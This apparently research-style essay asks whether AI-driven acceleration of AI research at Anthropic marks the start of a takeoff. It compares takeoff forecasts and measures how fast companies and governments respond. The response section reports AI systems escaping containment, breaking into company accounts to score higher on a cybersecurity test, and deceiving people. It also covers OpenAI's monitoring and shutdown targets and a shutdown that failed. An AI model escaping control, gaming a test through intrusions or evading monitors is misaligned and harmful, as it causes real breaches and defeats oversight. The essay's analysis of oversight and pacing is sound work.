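Tadepalli considers two other defences of METR's figure. The first is that Anthropic might have been slow to move chips into research. But for AI's share of the joint effect to reach 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading companies did not think about compute allocation every month. The second is that labour might matter far more than the formula assumes. If labour's exponent were 0.9, AI's share of the whole acceleration would rise to 72% at constant costs. But Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend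 less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input according to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55. At 0.4, AI's share would fall to 32%.

How much of the speed-up is credited to AI rather than compute matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If much of the speed-up came from research compute, the case for attributing it to AI is weaker, and the limits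 on research compute that Tadepalli favours would slow progress more.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. It also gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. A record of the company's research compute over the past two years would be more useful and would settle much of the argument.

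Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%. If the 12% is the compute that AI systems consumed while doing research, people's projects, including experiments and training runs, took most of the rest. Anthropic could then double its AI workforce by cutting everything else in the research budget by about 14%. AI labour would use fairly little compute, and the compute needed to test the AI systems' ideas would be the scarcer input.

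One week's figures can't show whether research compute has grown faster than before, so they neither confirm nor refute Tadepalli's argument. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic stopped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion. That check alone would not have answered Tadepalli's question, which depends on how total research compute changed over time.

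### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind had more chips than Anthropic at the end of 2025 and has leading models. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

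*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview published on November 29. His claim may be consistent with the October report. AI can do a large share of the work without raising the overall pace, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the measured trend, which was flat.

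The companies' results may differ because Anthropic uses AI more effectively, because its earlier slow stretch exaggerates its acceleration, or because the two internal indexes aren't comparable. Both companies were reporting on themselves, although METR examined Anthropic's data. Google DeepMind's result makes it harder to argue that access to a strong model is enough to double a company's pace.

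### A one-time jump or a feedback loop

A doubled pace could mean that Anthropic made a single large gain in productivity and will gradually return to its old pace, that it now has a faster but steady pace, or that each generation of AI is speeding up the next by more than the previous generation did. Only the third would be a self-reinforcing takeoff.

The research equation shows why these are hard to tell apart in the first year. If λ and β are both one and research effort grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency also grows 2.5-fold a year. If research effort then jumps sixfold once and returns to its usual growth, efficiency grows tenfold in the first year after the jump but only 3.25-fold in the second, because researchers have used up many of the easier ideas. If software supplies half of all progress, the overall pace is 1.8 times the old rate in the first year and 1.1 times in the second,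 whereas METR's estimate of 1.9 covers only one year.

The most recent scores are some evidence against a single jump. With only the public models, the data fit one step up at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data no longer fit this pattern once the newer internal models are included, and that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single unusually large training run would naturally explain one step up, but METR's finding on training compute makes that less likely.

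The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is not good evidence that the acceleration is increasing. Both numbers are averages since the break in late 2025, and the change is small compared with METR's interval. The staff's estimates of their own productivity rose more, from fourfold in the spring to twelvefold in October. A strengthening feedback loop would produce such a rise, but the figures come from different surveys, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Several forecasters have nevertheless shortened their timelines since METR's report.

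Anthropic's growth could also reinforce itself, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the compute to build better models. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of the increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. Combined revenue growth could therefore speed up even though no single company was growing faster than before. This loop would accelerate AI progress too, but it requires a continuing supply of new chips, so a compute shortage would slow it directly.

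## Forecasts of how long a takeoff would take

Anthropic's faster pace could be the start of a takeoff, and several forecasters have estimated how long one would last. Their estimates range from a few months to many years. Some forecasters assume that no new chips arrive, some that compute keeps growing much as it does now, and some that AI also speeds up chip-making. They also define the start and end of a takeoff differently, so two forecasts that seem similar may disagree.

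### If no new chips arrive

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after an AI company fully automates its research. They assume the company replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally able and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They also assume that the company gets no new chips from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

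The simulation assumes that AI software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. Automation speeds this up immediately. After that, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. As in other models with fixed compute, the return on research effort, r, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The simulation adds p, which measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. Because p is well below one, the pace changes only gradually. With r at 2.5 and p at 0.3, software has to double five or six times before the pace itself doubles.

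Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from a range.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Return on research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the limits of software | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, and they assume that half of that progress came from compute and half from software. Software alone would therefore need to make six years' worth of its usual gains to deliver three years of AI progress, which is the time that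 separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

Nearly all of the 60% chance of fitting three years of progress into one comes from the initial jump in pace, not from a runaway feedback loop. If the pace never changed after automation, a sixfold jump would be enough, and the chance of a jump at least that large is 60%. Fitting ten years into one would take a twentyfold jump, which has a 17% chance. The full simulation gives 57% for three years and 18% for ten. The feedback loop matters more over short periods. Without it, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be 21% instead of 41%.

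Progress slows because software can't improve forever. The simulation lowers r by the same amount at each doubling, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below one a sixth of the way to the limit, which in the middle case is after about two orders of magnitude of improvement. Each doubling then takes longer than the last. With every input at its middle value, the pace never gets more than about a third faster than just after the initial jump, and the first year brings about four years of progress. Davidson and Houlden say the assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong. Returns might stay high until software is close to the limit, or they might collapse much earlier because further improvements require huge experiments that nobody has the compute to run.

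Davidson and Houlden reached their middle value of r by making five adjustments to 1.4, the value measured for image recognition. They doubled it because better training also makes AI more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for fine-tuning and similar methods. They cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to explore. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software improves. The two cuts for fixed compute remove more than half of the value, so the forecast makes a large allowance for the shortage of chips. But only the cut from 3 to 1.7 is based on data, and those data come from image recognition.

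The size of the initial jump is even more of a guess. Five AI researchers surveyed expected overall progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast, with an average equivalent to a tenfold jump for software. Other methods gave estimates of 15-fold, 21-fold and 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose eightfold to be cautious, since weaker AI would already have made some of the easy gains.

Their equations also assume an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute, so research speed has no upper limit. If research could speed up at most five- or sixfold, as the manufacturing figure implies, three years of progress would barely fit into one year.

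Allowing time to train new models hardly changed the results. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%, but that version also assumed a higher r and more distant limits.

### If compute keeps growing

A real takeoff would begin with many chips already on order. Davidson's 2023 "compute-centric" model, also called the Full Takeoff Model, allows for this. It uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much training compute human-level AI would need. It then divides AI research and chip research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows.

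Takeoff speed in this model depends heavily on the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. Suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Crossing it would take 3.4 years if compute grew fivefold a year and about 4.5 years if it grew 2.5-fold. AI would shorten both times by helping with the research as it took over more tasks.

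With Davidson's settings, his model predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected, and newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson did not intend his model as a good guide to what happens after AI takes over all the research.

The AI Futures Model, which the project published in December 2025, covers that period too. It has three stages:

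1. AI comes to do all of an AI company's coding. The model dates this mainly by extending METR's time horizons, with adjustments for slower growth in compute and staff and for AI's help with research.
2. AI develops "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. When it matches the best human researcher, the company no longer needs people for AI research.
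3. AI improves itself until it is far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project calls superintelligence.

In this model, research compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Once AI does all the coding, writing code faster adds little, because the company is already short of compute to run it. Better research taste still helps, because the company learns more from each experiment. With fixed compute, the takeoff can therefore accelerate only if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

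If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before in the middle case. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each took at most 70% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, five doublings take more than seven months in the middle case and less than three months in those 17% of simulations.

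When research taste can't sustain the acceleration, a company needs more chips to reach superintelligence, so the length of the takeoff depends heavily on how fast compute grows. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy, and partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

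Slower compute growth also delays the start of the takeoff. The project's previous model, built for its *AI 2027* scenario, forecast superhuman coding for January 2027 on its faster setting, and the new one forecast it for December 2031. About one year of the difference came from expecting slower growth in a leading company's compute and staff, and another from counting experiment compute as an input. Two more years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding.

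Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further, not counting any help from AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the project's forecasts, suspects that a later takeoff could be extremely fast, because a huge amount of compute will have built up by the time AI can automate research. This is the old worry about a hardware overhang, but the model doesn't reproduce the effect. In its simulations, early takeoffs also tend to be fast.

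The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates but used a better method, which extends the trend in how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would correspond to full automation. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The group also began to simulate the training of each new model, which made its forecast takeoff somewhat slower.

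Time horizons have proved a poor basis for predicting the date of full automation, since nobody knows what horizon corresponds to it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that direct estimates of AI's contribution to research would reduce the uncertainty more than time horizons do. Its model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it forecasts when automation will happen but not the takeoff afterwards.

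### After METR's report on Anthropic

The biggest change came in November, after METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

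All the forecasters in the group now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. For these forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Several simple extrapolations agree fairly well on when AI could replace those researchers. Extending the recent growth in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending the staff's estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 if it keeps only the simulations in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of just 1.2-fold in May.

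I would put little weight on the February date.

This forecast comes from simulations that the model had treated as very unlikely, so the model may be wrong in some other way. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but they assume that whatever drove the recent trend will continue, including any unusual growth in research compute. The 1.7-fold speed-up also depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. That figure is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, while the 44% that Tadepalli calculated at constant compute costs would give only a 1.4-fold speed-up.

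Cotra also made a naive extrapolation from METR's report, which reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. How much progress a year brings depends on how quickly the pace compounds. If progress now runs at twice its old rate and stays there, the next year brings two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles every year from that starting point, the next year brings 2.9 years of progress, and if it doubles every four months, 6.7 years. METR made only a single comparison between one year and an earlier period, which isn't enough to tell which of these cases is right.

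Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. The METR report persuaded Davidson that AI will automate research sooner, and made accelerating progress afterwards seem somewhat more likely. It counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster, but it does not test the more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. It also does not show what would happen if training runs stopped growing and researchers could no longer find methods that work only at larger scales.

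AI that can automate AI research may still not beat experts in every field. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Progress in other fields might depend on collecting data from them, which could take much longer.

Other forecasters mostly fall between these positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and reports that Paul Christiano, who proposed the 2018 definition of a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a longstanding sceptic of software-driven explosions, puts the chance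 at about 20% and has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

### If AI speeds up chip-making

AI could also increase the supply of compute. Forethought describes two ways this could feed back into AI progress. AI could take over research at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and the chip-equipment maker ASML, so that existing factories produce better chips. AI and robots could also build and run more factories, along with the mines and transport that supply them. In both cases, the extra computing power would support more capable AI, which could improve chip-making further.

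Both loops would be slow to take effect because new chip technology takes many months to develop and new factories take years to build. AI would also probably take over this work later than it takes over AI research. Much of the knowledge in chip research is held outside AI companies and passes from expert to apprentice, and testing an idea often requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

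The slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating once they start. Forethought puts the chance at about 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone, if regulation and other human obstacles don't interfere. Doubling the effort put into hardware research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as they have the materials. With all three loops running, the chance rises to about 90%.

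If a shortage of experiments limits research speed, that limit rises in proportion to research compute. But new chip designs would raise it only slightly during a short takeoff. Suppose that at the start of an eighteen-month takeoff, AI designs a chip twice as fast as the one it replaces, and the chip takes nine months to reach data centres. If the compute stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, about half of the stock at the end of the takeoff would have been added in the last nine months. The new design would therefore raise the final stock, and the limit, by about 50%.

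Compute growth could have a much larger effect over several years. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software advances quickly for about three orders of magnitude, then slows until better and more plentiful chips start a second acceleration. In that case, a limit on compute could split a takeoff into two fast periods with a slower one between them.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a small survey that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran in August 2025, before most of this evidence existed. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events.

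The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed. METR defined this as a two-year period ending before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The AI experts gave a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up. When METR asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. The superforecasters' lower initial forecast therefore came largely from doubt that AI would become that capable so soon.

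The medians are weak evidence about the true chance, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. They do show how unexpected the events of 2026 were, even to people who followed AI closely.

### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Assumption about compute | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Fixed | Progress within one year once AI does all AI research | About 60% for more than 3 years' worth, 20% for more than 10 |
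| Davidson's compute-centric model, 2023 | Grows, with AI helping to improve chips | Arrival of human-level AI | 2040; late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Lifland's settings | Grows, but more slowly than before | Automated coding to superintelligence | 26% in under 1 year, 43% in under 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Keeps growing | AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
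| Cotra, November 2026 | No faster growth in training compute | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI improves chips and builds more of them | Whether progress accelerates | About 90%, eventually |
| METR survey, 2025 | Left to the forecasters | Threefold acceleration over two years before 2029 | 20% (AI experts), 8% (superforecasters) |

The fixed-compute forecast starts later than the others, so it doesn't look slower, even though one might expect it to. Davidson and Houlden start counting when AI can already do all AI research, while the AI Futures Project starts when AI can do all the coding but may still have poor research taste. A company could spend much of a three-year takeoff getting from automated coding to fully automated research.

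### The guesses that matter most

Only some of the numbers in these models come from data. The AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses, and Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most one significant figure of their results seriously. Running thousands of simulations shows what the guesses imply and which ones affect the results most, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

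In the AI Futures Model, takeoff speed depends most on how fast research taste improves. This rate accounts for most of the difference between the project's 2025 takeoff forecasts and the faster ones in *AI 2027*. The project had no direct data on research taste, so it looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. By August 2026, Lifland's middle estimate of the rate was 2.3 and Kokotajlo's was 3, on the model's own scale. Lifland had raised his from 2.1 because of an early evaluation of research taste, and better evaluations could narrow the disagreement considerably.

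According to Davidson and Houlden, the initial jump in the pace of progress matters most over a year, and its size depends on how well a sudden abundance of labour can make up for scarce compute. A ceiling on that jump would rule out the most extreme forecasts but might not make a takeoff slow. If compute limited overall progress to five times its recent pace, three years of progress would take only about seven months, and ten years would take two.

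## Whether people would have time to respond

Forecasts of how long a takeoff would last range from a few months to many years. Slower compute growth would probably lengthen it, but the extra time would help only if people could respond within it. They would have to notice that AI progress had sped up, decide what to do, change how AI companies work and, for the most lasting changes, pass laws or agree on treaties. Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest roughly how long these steps take, although nobody has yet had to respond to a full takeoff.

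### Noticing

According to METR's figures, Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025. METR published them in November 2026, so outsiders waited about a year for a careful measurement.

Some people suspected an acceleration sooner, but the early evidence was ambiguous. When scores jumped earlier in 2026, Todd pointed out that Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and might have caught up or done one unusually large training run. Todd did not think AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to start a feedback loop. In July, Kwa guessed that AI might double the overall pace of Anthropic's research within about a year. Four months later, METR reported that the pace of progress had doubled, though it did not attribute all of the increase to AI.

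A single new model is weak evidence of a trend, and leading models appear only every few months, so confirming that the pace of progress has doubled takes several releases. People would notice a tenfold acceleration sooner, and they would notice either change sooner if they were already measuring progress. METR needed only 12 weeks from its first day at Anthropic to publication, and Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

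Outsiders also depend on companies to tell them what has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI itself may have taken some of those three months to find the breach, but a government trying to follow a takeoff would learn of it just as late either way.

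### Stopping work inside a company

AI companies can stop their own work much faster than that. In July, OpenAI agents broke into accounts at several companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then set targets for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and for staff to pause the run if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

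OpenAI soon had to meet these targets in a real incident. On September 20, a research model reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that should have been offline. The alert came within 15 minutes, half the time OpenAI had promised, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The whole response took nearly three times as long as the one-hour target. By November, OpenAI had a system that could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

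OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

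A company can therefore halt dangerous work within hours and keep it halted for a week or two. That is long enough to fix a security flaw, but probably not to find out why a model behaves badly and train a better one. No leading company has yet stopped all its frontier training for months.

### Deciding

Agreeing that a slowdown is necessary has taken longer than carrying one out. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In August, Anthropic still argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Amodei called for the industry to slow down on September 12. On November 30,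 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January (BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement, but four months passed between it and the company's delay of at least six weeks. If time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, they more than doubled while Anthropic was deciding.

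### Passing laws

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Two state laws on leading AI developers can be used to measure how quickly these institutions act.

California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, just under a year after its introduction. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Wiener had introduced in February 2024. Counting from that first attempt, California took almost two years.

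New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and it takes effect 22 months after its introduction, on January 1, 2027. Neither law requires a company to slow down. Both examples also make legislation look faster than it usually is, because most bills never become law.

The table compares these times with a takeoff of nine months and one of four years.

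| Response | Time taken | Share of a nine-month takeoff | Share of a four-year takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI stops a run by hand | under 3 hours | almost none | almost none |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 4% | 1% |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic | 12 weeks | 31% | 6% |
| Notice to Australia of the Medicare breach | about 3 months | 33% | 6% |
| Anthropic, from the July statement to announcing a delay | 4 months | 46% | 9% |
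| SB 53, from bill to force | 12 months | 133% | 25% |
| RAISE Act, from bill to force | 22 months | 244% | 46% |

Some of these steps have to follow one another. If a government waited for an investigation like METR's, took four months to decide and then legislated as fast as California, it would need about 19 months. A four-year takeoff would allow time for that and even for a second law correcting the first, but a nine-month takeoff would be over before the first law took effect.

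Governments move faster in an emergency that everyone can see. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over Covid-19. AI could cause an equally obvious emergency, but a takeoff inside a few companies might not look like one until late. Officials can also prepare. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already order companies to slow down with little setup time, and that preparation would make the order cheaper and more effective.

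The time needed for a treaty is harder to estimate because no such treaty exists. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far short of a limit on either country's AI. The AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to take longer to set up than domestic rules, because the two governments would have to agree on details such as who does the audits.

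### What slower compute growth could add

Suppose a takeoff would last 18 months if compute grew fivefold a year, but compute grows only 2.5-fold. If algorithmic efficiency still triples every year, progress runs at about 74% of the original pace and the takeoff lasts 24 months. If progress is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it runs at 57% and the takeoff lasts nearly 32 months. Slower compute growth therefore adds between 6 and 14 months, enough for a response that needs 19 months to arrive before the takeoff ends.

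If a takeoff would otherwise last nine months, the same calculation extends it to 12 to 16 months, which is still too short for that response. A four-year takeoff would allow enough time even without the slowdown. On these numbers, the natural slowdown in compute growth makes the biggest difference to legislation if the takeoff would otherwise last one to two years. The effect could well be smaller, because both calculations leave out any extra speed from AI researchers, and because chips already on order would keep arriving for much of the takeoff.

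The extra months would also give researchers more models to study. With a new generation every three months, a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute over 18 months would take six steps of roughly sevenfold each. Over 24 months it would take eight steps of about fourfold, and over 32 months ten steps of roughly threefold. Tests of one model are a better guide to the next when the gap in capability is small, and more generations give a company more chances to correct a problem it finds. This assumes that companies keep to the same schedule. A company short of chips might instead train fewer models and make each as large as it could.

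If progress depends on new chips, governments can also watch the construction of large data centres, which takes years and is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that the wait will lengthen as projects grow, which would give more notice of the biggest increases. Only a few companies supply chips and memory, so a government that wanted to slow the growth of compute would have few firms to deal with. Officials can count chips and withhold them, which they can't do with an idea for a better training method once it has spread.

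### Why the time might not help

A weakness in this argument is that a takeoff might not need new chips. If AI researchers find much better algorithms, effective compute can rise quickly in existing data centres. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre's chips are serving customers or testing new training methods, and a company may use its most capable model internally for months before outsiders know about it. Visible construction therefore gives good warning of a takeoff driven by hardware but almost none of one driven by software, which is likely to be faster.

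Companies can also get more research compute without buying any chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives one example of a company that already uses 66% of its compute to make AI more capable. Switching the rest to this work, including the chips that serve customers, would increase the compute for it by half, equivalent to about five months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. A company that used most of its chips for customers could gain much more. There is also more compute to draw on outside the leading companies, since Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Diverting chips from customers reduces revenue, but a company that thought it was a few months from superintelligence might consider the loss worthwhile.

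Even if people have time to respond, AI companies may spend it competing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by carrying on while the others stop. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the November essay, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies usually stay within a few months of one another and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company that gives up three months could therefore lose its position.

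Unlike an agreement, a shortage slows rival developers without requiring them to trust each other. But a developer with long-term contracts for memory and data centres would be slowed less than one without them, and might pull ahead. A shortage also doesn't make companies put their scarce chips into safety research. It might well lead them to use fewer chips for it, since safety work competes with capability work for the same chips.

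### Slowing down on purpose

A natural limit also starts and ends regardless of when it is needed. A memory shortage ends when new factories open, whether or not anyone has learned to control the latest models. A deliberate limit can begin when AI becomes dangerous and last until safeguards are ready, but somebody has to impose it and others have to comply. Evidence that compute growth will slow by itself is therefore little help in judging whether a deliberate slowdown would work, and vice versa.

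Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take control of computers across the whole internet. Both California and New York took longer than that to pass a law and bring it into force.

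Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so there is a lot to learn from them, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The September plan had three parts:

- Outside evaluators work inside each leading company. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
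- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX backed the call to slow frontier development within hours, while NVIDIA's Jensen Huang disagreed and Washington dismissed it as a hoax. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes mixed reactions among policymakers elsewhere. According to TechSpot, the companies' agreement helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, which helps explain why Amodei wanted government support for coordination.

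Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when the essay came out. Karpf's concern is that companies will choose a speed limit that doesn't hurt their business. Anthropic's later decisions give this objection some support.

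In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, which it may lengthen. Safety and security research can use the new model immediately.

In an eighteen-month takeoff with six generations of models, a 14-day wait for each generation could add up to 12 weeks, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could add up to 12 to 18 months. The actual delays would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. But the same wait slows development proportionally more as the cycle speeds up. If AI cut the time for each generation from three months to one, even a 14-day wait could lengthen the cycle by almost half.

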